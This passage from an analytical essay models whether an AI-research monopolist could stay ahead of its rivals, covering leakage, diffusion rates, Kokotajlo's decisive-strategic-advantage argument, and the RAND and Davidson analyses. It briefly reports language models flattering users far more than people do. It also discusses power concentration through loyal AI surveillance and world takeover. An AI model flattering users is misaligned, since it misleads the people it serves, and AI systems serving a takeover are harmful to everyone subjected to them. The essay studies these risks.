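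The quiet life that Hicks said monopolists enjoy would matter less as well. AI researchers would keep working without the prospect of promotion or fame, so 100,000 copies might continue to run experiments even if the owner were content. But somebody would still have to decide to use the computing power for research, so AI would remove laziness among the staff more reliably than in the owner.

A monopolist could also preserve its know-how much better, because AI workers can log every experiment, including details that seem unimportant at the time. If the makers of Fogbank had kept such records of their ingredients, a later team could have searched them to find how its own ingredients differed.

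The greater danger is that all the researchers would think alike. Suppose that ten independent laboratories each have a 30% chance of thinking of the right approach to a problem. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

If ten laboratories instead run copies of one model that all propose the same approaches, the chance stays at 30%, however many copies they run. Real copies differ somewhat because their answers are partly random, so the actual chance is somewhere in between.

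Studies so far suggest that ideas produced with AI tend to repeat. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues had a Claude model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic were not duplicates. In a 2025 paper, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch compared ideas that people had produced with and without ChatGPT. Asked to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, nine of the people using ChatGPT independently named theirs Build-a-Breeze Castle.

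Using models from several companies may not do much to prevent stagnation. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Many models learn from similar text and go through similar training, so they may share habits even when competing companies build them.

These tests used short prompts and older models. A monopolist could give each copy different instructions, background reading and parts of the problem, which should produce more variety. Similar ideas can still be new. In 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found weaknesses that human cryptographers had missed for many years.

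Across science as a whole, AI seems to cause a different kind of narrowing. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Qianyue Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.6% smaller range of topics, and scientists built on and responded to one another's work 22% less. AI seems to draw scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

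Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so AI probably doesn't explain all of their success. Also, in most of the papers, human researchers used AI as a tool, often long before today's agents existed. The 4.6% loss is small, and a monopolist could order some of its AI workers to study neglected subjects, which nobody can order a whole scientific community to do. But it would first have to know which subjects were worth studying, and AI is still poor at judging proposals.

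Flattery is a more serious problem for a ruler. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Developers can reduce this tendency, and the AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested did so in small models. But a ruler who enjoys agreement has little reason to ask them to, and he could even retrain his AI researchers to share his favourite theory.

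A ruler who retrained every copy of his only research model would have more control over science than Stalin did. Some Soviet geneticists kept working quietly in institutes run by physicists, and were there to rebuild the field after Lysenko fell from power. The ruler would have no researchers like them left. Keeping an old copy of the weights would preserve the version that was better at science, but someone would have to be willing to run it and believe its answers.

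An error the ruler favours does more damage the longer experiments take to expose it. Faulty code fails its tests and a flawed chemical reaction produces the wrong substance, whatever the ruler thinks. AI research should therefore stay reliable longest in fields with quick, clear results. It is more likely to drift into error where tests take years or results need interpretation, as in agriculture, economics or plans for controlling a future AI system.

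### Does a slow monopolist lose?

A monopolist that stagnates loses its position only if somebody else is advancing. Suppose that it is D years ahead, counting in years of its rival's research, and that it now progresses at a fraction v of the rival's pace. With no copying in either direction, the rival draws level after

D / (1 − v) years.

| Monopolist's pace, compared with the rival's | Starting 2 years ahead | Starting 10 years ahead |
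|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 years | 100 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 20 years |
| 0% | 2 years | 10 years |

The rival never catches up as long as the monopolist remains at least as fast. A monopolist with far more AI researchers can therefore waste a great deal of effort without losing its lead. Even if ten times as many researchers made it only three times as fast as its rival, the rival would gain on it only if it lost more than two-thirds of that speed.

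A monopolist that notices a rival approaching can also speed up again. A company that has cut back a human laboratory needs years to rebuild it, but one that has moved its chips from research to serving customers could move them back in days. In this respect, AI would make slowing down less dangerous for the monopolist, as long as it knew what its rivals were doing. If they also kept their best models secret, it might find out too late.

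Intel's later history shows how a dominant company can misjudge this. AMD was weak for most of the decade after 2006, while Intel still led the world in making chips. Intel's next manufacturing process then arrived in 2019, about three years late. By then TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips others design, had overtaken Intel, and AMD was using TSMC's factories to build better processors. The delay may have been due more to an overambitious design than to complacency, but it ended Intel's lead because TSMC, which was outside Intel's usual contest with AMD, had kept advancing.

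Some rulers have chosen to hold back new technology. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give the example of Francis I of Austria, who discouraged factories and rejected a plan for a steam railway because he feared it might bring revolution. A ruler can have a much stronger reason to reject an invention than Arrow's monopolist, who risks only the profits from its old product, because the ruler may lose his throne. Austria's neighbours went ahead with railways, and when Prussia attacked in 1866, it could bring up its armies on five lines, while Austria had one.

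The Tokugawa shoguns of Japan could stay in power for much longer without keeping up with foreign technology. They cut off most foreign trade and travel in the 1630s, and no foreign power seriously challenged them for over 200 years. In 1853 an American squadron that included steam warships arrived to demand access to Japanese ports, and the shogunate fell 15 years later. The shoguns had firmly controlled potential challengers inside Japan, but they could not slow technological development abroad.

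A monopolist that could stop research everywhere else would not have this problem. If it had the kind of dominance that Finnveden and colleagues describe, with loyal AI systems watching everyone who might build a competitor, it could stop improving and stay in power. Its subjects would go without medicines that further research would have discovered, and they would live with mistakes that nobody was allowed to correct. The monopolist would still need enough skill to keep its surveillance working and its AI systems loyal, but it wouldn't have to outpace anyone.

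## How much leakage is enough to keep rivals in the race?

A rival that copied nothing would never catch a monopolist that did research at least as fast. But something nearly always leaks, so the outcome depends on whether copying closes the gap faster than the monopolist's research widens it.

### A model of the gap

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much leakage a rival needs. Let G be the monopolist's advantage in log capability, which is the natural logarithm of its capability divided by the rival's. At G = 0 the two are equal, and at G = 1 the monopolist is about 2.7 times as capable. Let g and h be the yearly growth rates that the monopolist and the rival get from their own research. The diffusion rate is d, and s is the extra growth that the monopolist draws from each unit of its advantage. G then changes each year by

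(g − h) − (d − s)G.

Copying here acts continuously on the remaining gap, so it slows as the gap shrinks. At a diffusion rate of 0.8, copying alone would close about 55% of a gap in a year.

Suppose g = 1, h = 0.6 and s = 0, so being ahead doesn't make the monopolist faster. If d = 0.8, G settles at 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The rival then grows as fast as the monopolist, 0.6 from its own research and 0.4 from copying, and stays six months behind. If the monopolist closes enough channels to halve d, G settles at 1 and the lag doubles to a year. The lag grows slowly, taking about 1.7 years to make half of that increase.

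As long as s is zero, any leakage keeps the gap finite, but the gap can still be too large for the rival to compete. At d = 0.05, the rival would end up eight years behind the monopolist, which would be about 3,000 times as capable.

Gan (2026) derives the same rule for the gap in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of how rival countries could pause AI development. He also shows that if the leader stops, a rival needs longer than its lag to catch up, because there is less and less left to copy. In the example with d = 0.8, a rival six months behind would need nearly eight months.

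### When being ahead makes the leader faster

In AI research, s is probably above zero. A company with better AI researchers can use them to build still better ones, and it may earn more money to spend on chips. The rival's AI speeds up the rival's research too, so s measures only the extra speed from having the better system.

The table compares results with s = 0 and s = 0.5. In every case g = 1 and h = 0.6, and in the last case the monopolist starts six months ahead.

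| s | d | G | Monopolist's capability, compared with the rival's | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | Settles at 0.5 | 1.6 times | 6 months |
| 0 | 0.4 | Settles at 1 | 2.7 times | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Settles at about 1.33 | 3.8 times | About 10 months |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Grows without limit | 31 times after five years, about 3,800 times after ten | 17 months after five years, rising towards 27 |

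Halving the diffusion rate sets the rival back six months if s is zero, but puts it out of the race if s is 0.5. The monopolist closes the same channels in both cases, so no one can tell how much a channel matters without a rough idea of s.

To keep G from settling above some level, the diffusion rate must be at least

s + (g − h) / G.

A rival that can tolerate G = 1 needs a diffusion rate of 0.4 if s is zero, but 0.9 if s is 0.5.

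In the runaway case, the rival's lag in time still levels off, at ln(s/d) / (s − d), or about 2.2 years, because the rival copies from an ever larger stock of discoveries and so speeds up too. But the monopolist achieves more and more in those 2.2 years, and eventually the lag gives it an overwhelming advantage.

### Hoarded ideas and the clock

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who doubts that AI companies could keep China out, once confused these two ways of measuring a lead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he asked whether one AI project could gain the ability to take over the world even if progress were gradual and shared among many projects. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance at 30% or more.

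His argument began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If everything went 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years to about 4 months should be enough to do the same.

To show how a project might get that far ahead, he imagined projects that each choose whether to publish or hoard their discoveries. Each project can use its own hoarded discoveries and everything that has been published. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most to work with, so it can widen its lead over the second-best project without inventing more than the rest of the world combined.

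*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* acknowledges that its author had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, the ability to take over the world.) It compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the car that entered three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead.

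Published discoveries shrink the leader's lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 more ideas than its rival and each project gains 100 a year, so the lead is three years. If public research then raises both projects' gains to 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas take less than four months to gain. Kokotajlo concluded that a project making only a small part of the world's progress would find it very hard to keep a three-year lead while everything sped up, and he called his original argument wrong.

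The correction doesn't rule out a lasting monopoly. When a commenter asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". In the runaway case above, a lead of about two years would certainly be enough to dominate. His correction also depends on how much of the progress is public. If the leading laboratories stopped publishing and did most of the world's AI research themselves, there would be much less public progress to carry everyone forward. He thought that a company with 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff of several years could probably still get far enough ahead.

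### Research at machine speed, copying at human speed

In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo also claimed that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research, because the same kind of people would still be working in companies and governments and using more or less the same internet. He was not very confident of this, since new technology might make spying easier or harder. In the discussion below his review, he still thought the difference in speed would help a leader, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the effect of public progress.

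The model shows what is at stake. Suppose AI makes both sides' own research ten times as fast, and s is zero.

| g and h | d | G | Monopolist's capability, compared with the rival's | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 times | 6 months |
| 10 and 6 | 0.8 | 5 | About 150 times | 6 months |
| 10 and 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.6 times | 18 days |

If copying doesn't speed up along with research, the rival is still six months behind, but those six months now contain what used to be five years of progress. A monopolist could therefore gain an enormous advantage even if every channel for leaks stayed open.

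Kokotajlo's claim fits some channels better than others. A spy agency still needs months or years to recruit someone, and an employee who changes jobs can take only what they remember. Copying a file of weights may take hours, and if the US agencies are right about Moonshot, a rival can put a new model's answers to use within about seven weeks. A rival's AI researchers could also understand what it copies much faster than people could. But the rival would still have to train its own model, and more AI researchers do not make its chips faster. Copying will probably speed up, but by less than research does if chips limit copying.

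### Four thousand simulated races

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models a similar contest between two economic blocs. The model tracks the gaps between the leader and the follower in AI quality, AI adoption and amount of hardware, and in some versions also in capital. Together these determine the gap in income. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when the gaps reinforce one another and keep widening, so that the follower can't realistically restore the balance.

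If x is the gap in the quality of AI and z the gap in its effective use, x changes each year by

φ + λₓx + βz.

Here φ is a temporary head start, and β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely. λₓ corresponds to s − d in the simpler model. It is negative if copying outweighs the leader's ability to improve AI with AI, and positive otherwise. With λₓ at −0.14, the quality gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it.

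Sytsma lets λₓ range from −0.30 to 0.50. The lower end is based on studies of how quickly past research loses its value, usually estimated at about 15% a year, and allows for faster copying. For the upper end, he takes an estimate that AI software improves at a log rate of about 1.4 a year and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, adding three times the original rate. He counts half of the improvement as relevant and a quarter of the speed-up as staying with the leader, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5. Earlier research offers some support for the half, but the quarter is an assumption.

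He then ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing most of the parameters at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to it either quickly or slowly. On average across these eight combinations of head start and speed, 21% of the runs converged and 79% diverged. In 51% of all runs, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the other runs that diverged, the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

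The length of the head start hardly affected how many runs converged. It mattered mostly in races that were already diverging. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%.

The 79% mostly reflects the range of λₓ that Sytsma chose and is not a forecast. Every run with a positive λₓ diverges, and five-eighths of that range is positive. Among the roughly 1,500 runs where λₓ was negative, more than half converged and only 82 reached the hundredfold gap. Sytsma's fastest copying rate is also slow for AI. In Gan's model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month, a yearly rate of about 1.3, which is more than four times Sytsma's limit. The comparison is loose because Sytsma is describing technology across a whole economy, but faster copying would have made more of his runs converge.

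Those 82 runs also show an effect that the simpler model does not capture. Even when copying outweighs self-improvement, the leader can pull away if better AI leads to wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. If both sides have enough hardware, this happens when βρ is greater than λₓλ_z, where ρ measures how much better AI expands its use and λ_z how quickly the gap in use closes by itself. In 80 of the 82 runs, however, the decisive feedback loop involved hardware. The leader spent its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it use more AI, learn more and earn more, so a rival could lose even if it copied every published method.

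Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was already five times as rich. His most effective package slowed the leader's research, its learning from use and its investment in hardware. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs with a negative λₓ, but in only 12% of those with a positive λₓ. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. He concludes that when the follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts, and that it may act too late if it waits for proof.

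Late action fails in these runs partly because a fivefold gap is already growing toward a hundredfold one. In the simpler model, late leakage still narrows the gap. If d were 0.4 for ten years in the runaway case and then returned to 0.8, G would immediately start falling from 8.2 and would be back to about 2 after eight years.

That recovery assumes that a rival can copy the same share of any gap, however large. But stolen information helped East Germany most in industries that were already close to the Western level, which suggests that a rival far behind can use less of what it copies. If so, d falls as G grows, and a monopolist that blocks leaks for a few years might never need to block them again. Sytsma mentions the opposite possibility, that catching up gets easier as the gap widens. The gap would then eventually stop growing, though it could be very large by that point.

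### Could a leader block diffusion on purpose?

Tom Davidson reached a more cautious conclusion in an August 2025 Forethought post on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks the country that leads in AI probably could, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

Davidson's argument relies on something like a positive s. Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can use its output to build more workers, so a larger economy may grow faster. In Davidson's equation, a country that starts twice as large as another is three times as large once the larger country's economy has doubled, and 11 times as large once it has grown tenfold.

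Trade complicates this because countries that trade with each other grow more as a single economy would, so a country would need more than half of the world's output to leave all the others behind. The United States has about a quarter, but Davidson thinks AI could raise that share to about 70% if it boosted the United States about as much as the Industrial Revolution boosted Britain. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

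He considers diffusion the strongest objection. Countries such as Japan and China grew very fast in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had already developed. In AI, he says, OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. DeepSeek then built R1 by copying and improving American training techniques. He adds that spies and hackers are hard to stop, and that rivals can learn from products.

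Davidson expects a lot of diffusion even if nobody steals anything, because the leader's companies would profit from using their AI in foreign factories. Robots made there would build the next generation of robots in the same places, so the technology would stay spread out. He says he doesn't know how strong these forces will be.

He thinks a single company would have less trouble controlling diffusion than a country because it would be better coordinated, but its small size would be a problem. He imagines a company that has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If it had nine months before a competitor caught up, its physical capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's. He originally bet against this, but later found it more plausible because AI might improve a great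 deal before the physical growth began.

### What anyone has measured

Researchers have measured the lag best. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. It also estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla.

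Epoch AI's capability index gives a rough measure of how fast the leaders advance. The frontier has risen 14 points a year on this index since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The best open-weight models have been 8 points behind on average, which at that pace would be about seven months rather than four. The estimated lag evidently depends on how it is measured.

Nobody has measured d directly, because different mixes of copying and the rival's own research can produce the same lag. If g = 1 and s = 0, a rival stays six months behind when h = 0.6 and d = 0.8, but also when h = 0.8 and d = 0.4. If all copying stopped, the gap would grow twice as fast in the first case as in the second. The argument over Chinese models is largely about how much of their progress comes from copying. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that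 analysts don't think copying alone explains it.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, among other pressures. In the model with s = 0, a rise in the lag from seven months to nine would mean d had fallen by about a fifth, if nothing else had changed. But the export controls also reduce h.

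*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much there is to copy. It compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimates how much of each model's score on a broad knowledge test came from computing power, industry-wide progress and its developer's own methods. Among the best models, computing power explained 80–90% of performance. Over the period, industry-wide progress cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, while the computing power used for the top models grew about 5,000-fold.

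If that still holds, a leader's advantage is mostly its chips, which don't leak. Better security would then protect less than a monopolist hopes, and a rival with every secret but few chips would still fall behind. Secret methods matter more for small, cheap models, where some developers get the same score with a sixtieth of the computing power others need. But the data end before AI agents did much of the research, and one test score is a narrow measure of capability.

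The values of s are guesses. Sytsma says there is no precedent for estimating β and ρ, so he lets each vary between 0 and 1. A steady lag wouldn't show that leakage is enough either, because in the runaway case the lag levels off while G keeps growing. Observers would have to track the gap in capabilities between the two sides' systems, and the monopolist may not let them.

Gan's diffusion rate is a guess as well. He chose it to fit two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the follower is about six months behind and that it would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped. In his model, these imply that copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. In a simpler version, where both sides' own research runs at a constant speed, a four-month lag raises the share to 94% and an eight-month lag lowers it to 58%. A real pause would be a much better test.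 If the leader stopped and its rival slowed sharply as it caught up, that would mean the rival had mostly been copying.
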